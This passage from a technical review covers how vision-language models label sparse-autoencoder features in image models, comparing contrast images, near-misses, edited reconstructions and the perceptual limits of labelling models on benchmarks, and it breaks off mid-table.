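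With GPT-3.5 as the labeller, the simplest readable format raised the score by about 24% while using less than half as many tokens. Adding the activation values to the highlighted version lowered both the score and the rating. With GPT-4, the differences in both measures were not statistically significant, but the standard errors of its scores were around 0.005, so the test could easily have missed a difference of 0.01. The two score columns are not comparable because GPT-4 labelled a smaller sample of neurons.

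Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a prompt should include numbers only when testing shows that they help, particularly with a weaker labeller. The results don't show that Karmacharya and colleagues should remove the numbers from their prompts. In the text prompts, the values indicate which words in a passage activate the neuron, so they are more like a heatmap than like one number per image. GPT-5.5 is also far more capable than either model that Lee and colleagues tested.

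All five prompts used the same worked examples, reformatted to match, so the experiment doesn't show whether examples help or which ones to choose. It also didn't vary the role, the permission to refuse or list several concepts, or the level of generality. Advice on these points, and on ignoring overlays, rests on practice and reasoning. The format made less difference with GPT-4, but that doesn't mean these other choices stop mattering with better models. A capable labeller may cope with an awkward list of numbers, but it will probably still give only one phrase if told to give exactly one.

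There may also be a limit to how much better wording can help. In *From Activation to Intervention*, GPT-5.6-Terra had to choose which of two similar held-out images activated a feature more. It worked from either a description it had written from the top-activating images or the images themselves, with the active regions marked. It chose more accurately with the images in all eight combinations of dataset and vision encoder. The gap was less than one percentage point on ImageNet, but 1.2 to 5.9 points on photographs of birds and cars. The descriptions evidently left out some of the detail that distinguishes similar birds or cars. A prompt that asks for more detail might recover part of it, but for features that depend on such detail, it seems wise to keep the images alongside the label.

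## Adding images that do not activate the feature

A feature's top-activating images contain what activates it, along with whatever tends to appear with that. If a feature responds to saddles, nearly all of its top images will also contain a horse, a person and some grass, and the labeller can't tell from those images alone which of the four matters. A photograph of an unsaddled horse that does not activate the feature helps a lot, because it shows that a horse is not enough to activate it.

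The labeller can therefore take the properties that the top-activating images share and use the contrast images to drop those that also appear when the feature is inactive. The number of properties dropped depends on where the contrast images come from.

### Random, lowest-activating and near-miss images

Suppose the saddle feature has an activation of 0 on all nine images in this table, and the candidate labels are "horse", "person", "grass" and "saddle".

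| Type of contrast | Images | Labels ruled out | Labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A bus, a bowl of soup, a footballer on a pitch | "Person", "grass" | "Horse", "saddle" |
| Lowest-activating | A white wall, a night sky, a page of text | None | All four |
| Near-miss | A horse grazing, a girl riding bareback, a horse looking out of a stable | "Horse", "person", "grass" | "Saddle" |

Random images help rule out common properties as labels for the feature. If a property appears in a fraction $q$ of the collection, the chance that at least one of $n$ random images contains it is $1-(1-q)^n$. If people appear in 40% of photographs and horses in 1%, nine random images have a 99% chance of including a person but only a 9% chance of including a horse.

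The lowest-activating images are often no better. Most SAE features have zero activation on most images, so thousands of images tie for lowest, and a program that selects the "lowest" nine is choosing arbitrarily among them. For units that can have negative activations, the lowest-ranked images are meaningful, but they may show what suppresses the unit, which need not resemble the top images.

Near-misses resemble the top-activating images but activate the feature weakly or not at all. They are the most informative non-activating images, but someone has to find them. They can also leave a label too broad. If a feature labelled "saddle" does not activate on a saddle in a shop window, the right label is "saddled horse", and no picture of an unsaddled horse will show that.

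### Unrelated images as a reference

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, gave GPT-4o images that did not activate the feature and did not particularly resemble those that did. They studied SDXL Turbo, which generates images from text, so the images for each feature came from those the model had generated from 50,000 random captions.

GPT-4o first received five reference images on which the feature was inactive, then a series with activation rising from about 10% to 90% of the feature's maximum, and finally the five images with the highest average activation. The rising series has nine images according to the prompt, but four according to another passage in the paper. GPT-4o also received a "coldmap" for each activating image, a copy in which white covers the inactive regions and partly hides the weakly active ones. It had to reason in up to 400 words about what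 the activating images contained and the reference images lacked, then give a label of at most 15 words.

Unlike contrast images, the rising series includes images that activate the feature moderately, which a top-k set leaves out. If a feature's strongest images all show sunglasses and the middle of the series shows reading glasses, the series supports the broader label "eyewear".

Many of the printed labels are clear, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" and "Yarn and Knitting Textiles". Others are abstract, such as "Concept of containment or organized enclosure", and a few repeat words from the prompt, such as "Feature sensitivity focused on sneakers".

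Surkov and colleagues first tested the labels by measuring the CLIP similarity between each label and images. It averaged 0.21 for images from the top 5% for the label's feature, 0.12 for random images, and 0.25 for images generated from the label itself, which gives a rough ceiling. For the second test, they searched 1.5 million captions for the 100 closest to each label and used SDXL Turbo to generate images from those captions.

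| Share of the picture where the feature is active | Pictures drawn from captions close to the label | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 60% | 6% |
| More than 10% | 40% | 0.3% |
| More than 30% | 27% | 0.1% |

These labels clearly carry information about their features, but the results vary across features, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points in each row. A miss doesn't always mean the label is wrong, because SDXL Turbo sometimes ignores part of a caption.

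The effect of the reference images is much harder to judge, because Surkov and colleagues report no labels written without them. Five random images would include a horse only about 5% of the time, so I expect them to discourage generic labels more than they help separate saddles from horses. They also did not solve the problem of obscure features. The labels above all come from one block of SDXL Turbo, which largely sets the composition of the picture. The researchers found GPT-4o's labels unsatisfactory for the other three blocks they studied, where features have subtler effects.

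### Near-misses found by similarity

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* gives an automatic way to find a near-miss for each top-activating image. Write $a(x)$ for the feature's activation on image $x$, $\mu$ for its mean activation over the collection $X$, and $\phi(x)$ for the image's CLIP vector, scaled to length 1. The near-miss for the top image $x_k^+$ is

$$x_k^- = \arg\max_{x \in X,\ a(x) < \mu} \langle \phi(x_k^+), \phi(x) \rangle$$

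The program discards every image whose activation is at or above the mean, then takes the remaining image most similar to the top image according to CLIP. For a feature that is inactive on most images, nearly every image below the mean has an activation of zero. But a convolutional channel may be slightly active on most images, in which case a "near-miss" can still contain some of what the channel responds to.

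The researchers tested the effect on labels with six labellers, InternVL3 and InternVL3.5 at 8, 14 and 38 billion parameters. They chose the 200 features with the highest average activation from an SAE trained on CLIP's class token. Each labeller received a 3 × 3 grid of top-activating images, either alone or with a second grid of the nine matching near-misses, and had to return three labels of at most four words. When they provided both grids, the researchers asked for concepts present in every image of the first and absent from the second.

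Adding near-misses increased the average label length from 10.7 to 13.1 characters and the number of different labels among the 600 from 390 to 529. Neither change alone is strong evidence of better labels, since random phrases would also be long and varied. The labels' CLIP similarity to the top images rose by 1.0%, and their similarity to the near-misses fell by 0.6%. Both changes are in the right direction but small.

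The better evidence is the correlation between a feature's activation on held-out images and SigLIP's estimate of how well the label fits them. With contrasts, this correlation rose significantly for five of the six labellers, and InternVL3-38B had the largest gain, at over 18%. The researchers suggest that more capable models make better use of contrasts. In one example of how contrasts can help, a feature's top images were women in varied settings, and its near-misses were mostly men. Labels written from the top images alone tended to describe human activities, while those written with contrasts consistently named women.

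### Subtracting what the contrast images share

Contrasting images can also help a program choose among candidate labels after the labeller has finished. FALCON, a labelling method from 2023, extracted words separately from the highly and weakly activating images, then deleted any word that appeared in both lists. This removes partly correct words along with wrong ones. Only about 20% of neurons met FALCON's criteria for a clear explanation.

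The method that gives *Contrastive Semantic Projection* its name makes a gentler subtraction, on vectors instead of words:

$$v_k = \phi(x_k^+) - \gamma\, \langle \phi(x_k^+), \phi(x_k^-) \rangle\, \phi(x_k^-)$$

The second term is the part of the top image's vector that points in the same direction as its near-miss's vector. $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of that part to remove. The program sums the adjusted vectors, weighting images with higher activations more, and selects the label whose CLIP vector has the largest inner product with the sum.

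In a simplified case, the vectors have two entries, one for webs and one for spiders. A top image of a spider in its web has the vector (0.6, 0.8), and its near-miss, a spider on a wall, has (0, 1). The label "web" has the vector (1, 0), and the label "spider" has (0, 1).

| $\gamma$ | Adjusted vector | Score for "spider" | Score for "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
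| 1 | (0.6, 0) | 0 | 0.6 |

Without subtraction, the method picks the wrong label. The researchers found a real feature like this. Methods without contrasts labelled it "spider" or "garden spider", but those labels barely activated it, and one of its five top-activating images was a web with no spider. Subtracting the near-misses, which showed spiders and insects without webs, produced the label "spider web".

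Subtracting too much causes a different error. For a feature with the correct label "elephant", the near-misses were other animals from the same habitat. Full subtraction removed most of what elephants share with other animals, and the method returned "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it returned "african elephant".

Across 200 units from each of four subject models, full subtraction gave the highest mean activation on images generated from the label. For ResNet50 units, this mean was 34% of the unit's maximum on real images, up from 28% without subtraction. For features from a TopK SAE, it was 57%, up from 50%. The SigLIP correlation, averaged over the four models, rose only slightly, from 0.233 to 0.242. The method from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, which uses the whole range of activations, reached 0.276.

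Contrast images tend to make labels more specific, and a mean over generated images can favour a label that is too narrow, as in the leaf-vein example. Part of the larger gain may therefore reflect narrower labels rather than better ones. This is less of a concern for the InternVL test, which still found an improvement using correlation, a score that penalises a label for what it leaves out.

A test on skin photographs shows how much the label depends on the contrasts. The researchers studied a CLIP model specialised for skin lesions and used GPT-5.2 as the labeller, because the InternVL models tended to give generic, non-medical labels. For one feature, several methods gave the label "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photograph was taken. The subtraction method, using near-misses that were also close-ups as contrasts, gave "longitudinal nail streaks".

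The top images and near-misses in this collection had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, so full subtraction leaves a vector with only $\sqrt{1-0.96^2} = 0.28$ of its original length, and much of what remains may be noise. Half subtraction worked better, with a correlation of 0.253 against 0.216. Four of the five selection methods did better with labels written with contrasts than with labels written without them, and the fifth did about the same. With 64 features and standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03, the individual comparisons are rough.

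### A test with two similar images

If contrast images help to separate a feature from what usually appears alongside it, the benefit should be clearest when the test images are near-misses. The benchmark in *From Activation to Intervention* is a two-image test of this kind. GPT-5.6-Terra judges from different sets of evidence, and guessing would score 50%.

Researchers had already used similar tests with people. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants looked at reference images at the sides of a screen and chose which of two photographs in the centre also activated a channel strongly. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) describes sorting candidate reference images into nine groups by activation and taking one from each group for every trial, to keep the trials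 for a unit comparable.

The newer benchmark makes the choice harder by pairing images whose overall similarity exceeds that of 99% of random pairs. One image must lie above the 85th percentile of the feature's activations, and the other must activate the feature less than 15% as strongly. The researchers sampled 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and encoder and found five pairs per feature. They left out features with more than 20% of their activation on the background.

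The table gives accuracy in per cent for ImageNet and for NABirds, a collection of bird photographs. The subject models are DINOv3 and SigLIP 2.

| Evidence given to GPT-5.6-Terra | NABirds, DINOv3 | NABirds, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence written from top images | 62.8 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| Top images and reconstructions | 68.2 | 63.8 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
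| Top and lowest-activating images | 73.0 | 67.9 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| Top and lowest-activating images and reconstructions | 74.8 | 69.2 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

Adding the lowest-activating images raised accuracy in all eight combinations the researchers tested. The gain was 3.9 to 6.9 percentage points on two bird datasets and one car dataset, but only about 2 points on ImageNet.

This seems to favour arbitrary silent images, even though they ruled out nothing in the saddle example. The reason is probably that every image in NABirds shows a bird, so even an arbitrary silent image rules out "bird", "beak" and "feathers", much as a near-miss would. An arbitrary silent image from ImageNet may well show something unrelated, such as a bus. A similarity search is therefore probably unnecessary for a narrow collection but more useful for a broad one.

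### Edited images as contrasts

The reconstructions in the table take the idea of a near-miss further. Instead of searching for a similar image without the property, the researchers change the feature inside the subject model and turn the result back into a picture. If $z$ is the activation vector at a patch, $f_i(z)$ the feature's activation there and $w_i$ its direction in the SAE's dictionary, the edited vector is

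$$z' = z + (c-1)\, f_i(z)\, w_i$$

Setting $c = 0$ removes the feature, $c = 1$ changes nothing, and $c = 2$ doubles it. The edit applies only to the patches that together hold at least 80% of the feature's total activation in that image, with a minimum of four patches. A separate decoder then generates an image from all the patch vectors. GPT-5.6-Terra receives one version of each top image with the feature reduced and one with it increased.

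Ideally, the two versions show the same bird in the same pose with only one property changed. For one feature, the highest- and lowest-activating images suggested pale tail feathers, but they could also have indicated a prominent tail, a certain tail position or a bird in flight. Increasing the feature made the tail whiter, which supported colour over the other explanations.

Adding reconstructions to the top- and lowest-activating images improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations, though by no more than 1.8 points. On ImageNet with DINOv3, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.2%. This drop could be chance, since the standard error for 5,000 independent pairs is about 0.6 points. Adding reconstructions to the top images alone lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%, which is less likely to be chance.

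The researchers point out that ImageNet's broad categories make the pairs easier to tell apart. That would explain a small gain, but not a loss. Misleading edits could explain a loss, and there is some evidence of them. When the researchers ran edited pictures back through the subject model, the feature's activation had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. In the other cases, a picture described as "increased" would not have activated the feature more strongly.

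Class-token features have to be edited indirectly because the decoder uses only patch vectors. The researchers find the patch features that most influence the class-token feature and edit those together. These edits moved the target feature in the intended direction 87.0% of the time. But the two-image benchmark covers only patch features, so it doesn't show whether these more reliable edits also lead to better explanations.

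### From images to a sentence

The main table compares images with a sentence written from the top images alone. To test whether contrasts also improve the sentence, the researchers had GPT-5.6-Terra write one from each set of images for 200 NABirds features with DINOv3. They then repeated the two-image test, giving the model either the sentence or the images. They also computed the sentences' CLIP scores and their IoU with the active regions.

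| Images used | Accuracy with the sentence | Accuracy with the images | CLIP score | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 62.9% | 63.4% | 0.204 | 0.240 |
| Top and reconstructions | 64.7% | 65.4% | 0.202 | 0.234 |
| Top and lowest-activating | 67.3% | 69.4% | 0.202 | 0.248 |
| All three | 67.1% | 72.9% | 0.202 | 0.232 |

The most useful result for anyone who needs written labels is the rise from 62.9% to 67.3% when the labeller also saw the lowest-activating images. The CLIP score and IoU hardly changed, so a researcher who relied on them would have concluded that the added images didn't help. *From Activation to Intervention* attributes this discrepancy to the models behind those scores, which recognise birds well enough but are less reliable on fine details of plumage.

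The figures come from only 1,000 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 or 1.5 points. In another test with 200 features from the same dataset and encoder, top images with a coloured activation overlay reached 70.6%, compared with 63.4% here. This gap is unexplained. Either the choice of features matters a great deal or the set-ups differed, so the comparisons within the table are more reliable than the absolute values.

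The accuracy gap between using the sentence and using the images grows from 0.5 points with the top images to 5.8 points with all three sets. The researchers attribute this to the limited detail that one concise sentence can hold. For example, if a reconstruction shows a tail becoming whiter, slightly wider and more sharply edged, "bright white tail feathers" captures only the first change. Adding reconstructions to the top and lowest-activating images raised accuracy with images by 3.5 points but lowered accuracy with the sentence by 0.2 points, as expected if the sentence had no room for more detail.

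But the images may give GPT-5.6-Terra an advantage that has little to do with understanding the feature, because it can compare the test images directly with the references and choose the one that looks more like the top images. Matching the two test images for overall similarity reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. If a feature for white tails is active mostly on one species, the model could choose correctly by recognising the species, without noticing the tail. The researchers gave this problem as a reason for testing sentences as well.

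Choosing reference images from species that appear in neither test image could measure the shortcut. If the gap between sentence and images stayed the same, lost detail would be the better explanation. If the gap shrank, the images had probably been helping because they resembled a test image.

Another option is to turn the images into text before comparing them. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses this approach to describe neurons in the visual system of monkeys. The researchers gave Gemini 3.0 Pro detailed captions of each neuron's 15 most and 15 least activating images and asked what distinguished the two sets. They argue that vision-language models struggle to compare many images at once, while language models are good at finding patterns across many texts.

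This doesn't contradict the bird results, because the method uses text at a different stage. Thirty captions can hold far more information than one sentence, and the method compares the two sets after captioning them. It shares the weakness of Bai and colleagues' captions, because comparing captions cannot reveal white tail feathers that no caption mentions.

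## What the labelling model fails to see

Contrast images help only if the labeller can tell how they differ from the top-activating ones. Suppose a feature is active on dogs facing left. Its nine top-activating images show dogs of nine breeds in nine places, all facing left, and the contrast images show dogs facing right. A person would probably notice the direction fairly soon. A labeller that cannot distinguish left from right will answer "dogs" or name a difference that isn't real.

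The saddle feature needed more images because nobody could have worked out the correct label from its top-activating ones. The dog images already contain enough information to find the label. Showing a person the same images is a simple way to tell these two problems apart. If the person can name the property and the labeller can't, the problem is the labeller, not the images.

### Pictures that an encoder merges

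*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) traced some of these failures to the vision encoder. Many vision-language models use CLIP or a similar encoder trained on captioned pictures. A caption such as "a dog on a lawn" fits a dog facing either way, so this training may do little to make the encoder distinguish the two directions. The researchers collected "CLIP-blind pairs", which are visibly different images that CLIP maps to nearby vectors.

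To build the MMVP benchmark, researchers identified by hand a detail that CLIP had overlooked in each of 150 pairs of images and wrote simple questions about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The benchmark has 300 questions, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both of its questions correctly. A model that gives the same answer for both dogs gets half the questions right but none of the pairs, while random guessing between two options gets a quarter of the pairs. The models in the original test, including GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5, are now outdated, but researchers still use the benchmark, for instance in *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

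The mechanism affects labelling when the subject model distinguishes images that the labeller's encoder represents alike. DINOv2, which was trained without captions, may well distinguish images that would share a caption. In a simplified case, both models represent an image with two numbers, one for "dog" and one for direction.

| | Dog facing left | Dog facing right | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject model | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.28 |
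| Labeller's encoder | (0.99, 0.14) | (0.99, −0.14) | 0.96 |

An SAE trained on the subject model can easily learn a feature for the second number, which would be active on one dog and inactive on the other. The labeller's encoder represents the same difference less than a quarter as strongly. If the encoder's vectors for the two dogs were identical, no prompt could make the language model distinguish them.

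The vectors for the two images in a CLIP-blind pair are close but not identical, so a good language model might still use the small difference. The language model also usually receives a vector for each patch or block of patches, and these may differ even when CLIP's single vector for the whole image hardly changes. A CLIP-blind pair therefore suggests that a labeller may miss something, but doesn't prove that it will.

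Suppose a feature responds only to dogs facing left, and the labelling model calls it "dogs". A judge with a similar encoder would not catch the error. CLIP would give "dogs" about the same score whichever way the dogs faced. Tests that use the subject model's activations do show that something is missing. If half the pictures generated from "dogs" face left and activate the feature, and the other half and all the control photographs have zero activation, the AUROC is 0.75 when ties count as half a win. But a researcher who saw only that score might conclude that the feature was mixed, when it responds only to left-facing dogs.

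The mismatch is smaller but still present when the labeller and the subject model share an encoder, as in Ferrando and colleagues' study. Their SAEs take activations from the encoder's middle layer or a later one, and a difference that is clear there may become weaker by the last layer, where the language model gets its input.

It is unclear how much encoder mismatch lowers the quality of published labels. If the mismatch were the main source of error, labels for DINO features should be worse than labels for features of a text-trained model. In *From Activation to Intervention*, sentences written by GPT-5.6-Terra led to slightly more correct choices for DINOv3 than for SigLIP 2, on both ImageNet and bird photographs. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, because the two sets of features differ in other ways and OpenAI has not described GPT-5.6-Terra's encoder.

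### How well current models see

The other well-known study of the period, *Vision language models are blind* (2024), used simple drawings. The tasks in its benchmark, BlindTest, include counting how often two lines cross, naming the letter inside a red circle, following a coloured path and judging whether circles overlap. The drawings are so plain that a model cannot guess the answer from context, as *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) explains. The models of 2024 could count separate circles, but the researchers suspected that the models had something like blurry vision and would lose track of circles where they crossed. They therefore drew five to nine overlapping circles, arranged like the Olympic logo.

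Models have improved a lot since then. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models on 55 benchmarks, including BlindTest, and combined the results into scores for broader abilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest on every ability from the study shown in the next table.

For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions that people find easy. They kept a question only if three people, answering independently, all got it right. They then removed questions that models already answered reliably. The table gives the best score from each study as a percentage.

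| Ability | Best model, Rasheed and colleagues | People, same benchmarks | Best model, Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and orientation | 96.0 | 95.8 | 56.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 | 27.5 |
| Fine-grained discrimination | 86.1 | 96.5 | 83.4 |
| Colour | – | – | 69.2 |
| Line tracing | – | – | 84.0 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 | – |

The abilities in the two studies match only roughly. For example, the first row compares general two-dimensional spatial reasoning with questions about relative orientation and changes of viewpoint.

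The last column looks much worse mainly because of how Su and colleagues chose the questions. It shows that every model still often fails at some easy tasks, but not how common such failures are in ordinary use. However, its scores are higher than single-attempt scores would be, because a question counts as solved if any of three attempts is correct, whereas a labeller usually gets one. If the attempts were independent, a score of 27.5% on counting would mean a success rate of about 10% per attempt.

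### Orientation, position and number

In one question, Su and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-6 Astra, which way a small fox is looking. The correct answer is left, but each model answered "toward the observer" on all three attempts. The fox's head faces forward while its eyes turn to the side, and the researchers describe the error as collapsing a continuous range of directions into a few standard ones. The same error could give a feature for averted eyes the label "animals looking at the camera", which is worse than an incomplete label because it describes the opposite of what activates the feature.

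Labels for real neurons have similar gaps. In *Letting the neural code speak*, the descriptions that Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote for monkey neurons reliably captured what activated a neuron, but often didn't specify the position, size or angle at which it had to appear in the picture. The researchers noticed that newer generations of models did somewhat better. An exemplar grid also makes descriptions of position ambiguous, since "top left" could refer to a place in each photograph or to a cell of the grid.

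Researchers can test for orientation without relying on the labelling model by mirroring the top-activating images and running them through the subject model again. If the activation on images of dogs drops from 5 to 0, the direction the dogs face matters, and researchers can add it to the label. Rotating or shifting the images would test for angle and position in the same way.

Counting is the weakest ability in Su and colleagues' results, and some kinds of counting remain very hard for models on other tests too. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes four counting tasks with five questions each, such as counting regions or connected shapes. None of six models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, got more than 3 of the 20 right, while three people averaged 18.7. But counting scores can differ greatly between benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10.7% on Su and colleagues' counting questions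 and 62.4% for counting on PerceptionBench, according to results reprinted in *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026).

These scores probably overstate the risk of wrong labels. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, the correct answer is 106 rings, and the models' answers ranged from 16 to 171. Few features are likely to depend on whether a picture contains 106 rings or 100. A feature for pairs of birds is more plausible, and counting to two is much easier. For that feature, the more likely error is that the labeller answers "birds" because it has no reason to mention the number, even though it can count them.

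### Lines, textures and colours

Some features, especially in early layers, respond to simple geometry such as a crossing, a corner or a curve. If the labeller can't make out the geometry, it is likely to name the objects that contain it. It might label a feature for lines that cross at a right angle "fences and window frames", which would wrongly exclude a crossing in a drawing.

GPT-6 Astra's 84.0% on line tracing is encouraging, but judging by the scores, this group contains only 25 questions. The best score on following contours was 68.9%. In another example from Su and colleagues, a panda's shape is visible only from the way zigzag stripes bend. The models answered "cat", "tiger" or "fox", apparently relying on the ears and stripes rather than the whole outline. For the same reason, a labelling model could mislabel a feature that responds to an overall outline.

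When a labelling model misses a difference in texture, it is hard to tell whether it failed to see the difference or lacked the words for it. A subject model may have one feature for stripes that repeat every 8 pixels and another for stripes that repeat every 16. The two differ in spatial frequency, the number of light and dark alternations in a given width, but in ordinary English both are "stripes". *BabyVision* (2026) attributes current models' errors on early visual skills to a "verbalization bottleneck", in which the model loses whatever it cannot put into words. The best model in that study, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for people. A labelling model faces this difficulty twice, first in its reasoning and then in the label, which has to be in words.

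*Letting the neural code speak* offers some evidence about which neurons are hard to describe in words. The researchers generated images from Gemini's descriptions and predicted each neuron's response with a network trained on recordings from monkeys. They studied V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where neurons respond to edges and fine patterns, and V4, a later area with more complex responses. Images generated from descriptions of what silences a neuron brought the predicted responses of 97.6% of V4 neurons into the lowest 5% of their normal range, but only 56.6% of V1 neurons. Random images did so for 13.3% of V4 neurons and 23.5% of V1 neurons.

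The researchers suggest that language may be too coarse for V1, that the image generator may draw fine patterns inaccurately, or that too many different things silence a V1 neuron for one description to cover. One way to test whether the labeller can see a difference it fails to describe would be to have it sort unseen images by whether they activate the feature, as GPT-5.4 did for Dravid and colleagues, without writing a description first. If it sorts stripes correctly but labels both features "stripes", it can see the difference but lacks the words for it.

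Colour errors are easier to imagine. The ring question asked which rings were exactly the same colour as a marked one, and the best score on colour questions overall was 69.2%. A labeller should have no trouble with a feature for red things. But if a feature is active on rust-red feathers and not on scarlet ones, the labeller would probably answer "red feathers", which is too broad. Shifting the hue of the top-activating images in small steps and measuring the feature's activation would show how narrow its colour range is.

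### Small regions and similar species

A small active region is hard to see partly because it gets few image tokens, particularly in a crowded grid. Cropping and enlarging the region helps, but a patch of fur may be unrecognisable on its own. Chiaburu and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they cut images into squares for captioning. They warn that the number of squares strongly influences the quality of the explanations, and they settled on 4 × 4 after several attempts. Sending both the crop and the whole picture, with the region outlined, seems a sensible compromise.

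To tell similar species apart, the labeller needs to notice a small difference and know what it means. On PerceptionBench, fine-grained recognition was among the weaker abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, at 55.9%, compared with 76.7% for locating things. If a feature responds to one species of sparrow, a labeller that notices the streaks on its breast but doesn't know the species can still write a useful label, such as "small brown birds with streaked breasts". One that knows every sparrow by name but misses the streaks will write "sparrows" or name the wrong species. A wrong name may be more dangerous, because a precise species name sounds authoritative. Fine-grained recognition is also where written labels lost the most detail in the two-image tests on birds and cars.

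### Specialist images

The gap between what models know and what they can recognise is widest for specialist images. In Rasheed and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 86.0% on questions about medical images but only 23.8% on microscopy and pathology, where people scored 82.0% and a model designed for the task scored 57.1%. The general models could often find a cell's nucleus and trace its outline, but had trouble identifying the cell's type. A labeller with the same weakness could write a fluent medical description of a feature that responds to one type of cell and still name the wrong type.

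Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used a labeller with medical training, Google's MedGemma 27B. They trained SAEs on two subject models, the general-purpose DINOv3 and the biomedical image model BiomedParse, using 909,873 slices from CT and MRI scans. They then chose 100 features for each subject model for MedGemma to label.

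The researchers picked the five least similar images from each feature's 20 top-activating ones. This helps avoid sending five neighbouring slices of the same scan and helps rule out accidental similarities. A second instance of MedGemma 27B then received the same five images with five labels, one correct and four belonging to other features, and ranked the labels by how well they fitted the images.

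| Rank given to the correct label | DINOv3 features | BiomedParse features | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 70 | 20 |
| 2 | 11 | 17 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Mean rank | 1.26 | 1.48 | 3 |

These results are far better than chance, so the labels clearly carry information that distinguishes one feature's images from another's. It is much less certain how much of that information MedGemma got from the images themselves, because it also received metadata with each one, including the type of scan, its orientation, the anatomy and details about the patient. It could have written "axial CT of the abdomen" from the metadata alone.

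The choice of features makes this more likely. The researchers ranked features by a score $M(f) = C(f)\,S(f)$, based on lists of the organs in each of a feature's ten top-activating images. $C$ measures how much these lists overlap, averaged over all pairs of images. If one slice shows the liver, spleen and stomach and another shows only the liver and spleen, they share two organs out of three, so their overlap is 0.67. $S$ is high when a few organs account for most of the entries in the lists. The 100 chosen features are therefore those whose images most consistently show the same few organs, and organs are what the anatomy metadata records. A feature for a fine tissue texture that appears in many organs would get a low score and be excluded before labelling.

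The incorrect labels also came from randomly chosen features, so many of them probably described another body part or type of scan. Suppose a feature responds to a bright blood vessel in the abdomen. The judge would easily choose "abdominal CT" over "MRI of the knee", even though "abdominal CT" leaves out the vessel. The judge is also another instance of the labeller, so both miss the same details. Wesp and colleagues argue that separate calls with different prompts prevent the judge from recognising its own work. The judge does have no memory of the labelling call, but both calls still rely on the same encoder.

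A stricter version of the test would withhold the metadata, take the wrong labels from features that respond to the same organs, and use held-out images. MedGemma could also label some features from the metadata alone, to show how much the pictures add. Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation an important next step. Their scans also exclude pathological cases, so the study provides no evidence about features for disease, which doctors would probably care about most.

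### A bird in a blank picture

Labellers can also report things that aren't there. Gemma 3 27B described a plain white picture as a bird in flight, though the 4B and 12B versions both described it as blank.

The instruction implies that there is something to describe, and a larger model may be more likely to answer as if there were. Ferrando and colleagues print only one answer for each model, so it isn't clear how often any of the models would make the mistake.

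In Ferrando and colleagues' steering tests, the quality of the labels rose steadily from the smallest model to the largest, so smaller labellers are not necessarily safer. The largest model apparently does worse than the smaller ones only when there is nothing to describe.

The labeller's tendency to report a bird in a blank picture matters most for steering, since every steering label starts from a blank picture. If a feature's direction has little effect, the labeller may write what it would have written without steering. To check for this, Ferrando and colleagues tested features with labels obtained by steering with a different, randomly chosen feature. On generated images, these mismatched labels did about as badly as labels from random directions, so the labels as a group depend on the feature. A few individual labels could still be the labeller's default answer, so a careful researcher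 would double-check any that closely resemble its answer to a blank picture.

Ordinary labelling can come close to the same situation when a feature is active on one patch out of 4,096 and a mask hides the rest, because the labelling model then has almost nothing to describe.

### Grids with a known answer

The blank picture is a useful test because the right answer is known in advance. A researcher can test the properties discussed above in the same way. They build a grid of images that share exactly one property, send it to the labeller with the usual prompt, and check whether the label includes that property. The test uses no subject model, so a mixed feature can't cause a failure.

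Such a test would show whether the model notices a property unprompted and in several images, as a labeller must. Benchmark questions direct the model to the property by asking, for example, which way the dog is facing. If a model notices a property in 90% of individual images, and its errors are independent, it will notice it in all of five images 59% of the time and in all of nine only 39% of the time. A labeller can spot a pattern without reading every image correctly, but one or two misread images could lead it to reject the pattern. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), which tests detailed captions, found a similar problem within single images, where models often passed individual checks but failed when they had to get several things right together.

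For the dog example, the test could go as follows:

1. Collect photographs of dogs that differ in breed, background, size and lighting.
2. Mirror some of them so that all the dogs face left, and build 40 grids of nine.
3. Build 40 control grids from the same photographs, with the directions mixed.
4. Label all 80 grids with the prompt, layout and resolution planned for the real features.
5. Count how often the label mentions direction in each group.
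6. Ask the labeller directly which way each dog faces, and have a few people label the same grids.

The controls are there to catch a labeller that mentions direction whether or not the dogs agree. If it names the direction in 30 of the 40 test grids and 2 of the 40 controls, it can probably be trusted with features of this kind. If it never does so in the test grids, its true success rate is very likely below about 7%. The last step helps explain a failure:

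| Label from the grid | Answer to the direct question | Label from people | Likely cause |
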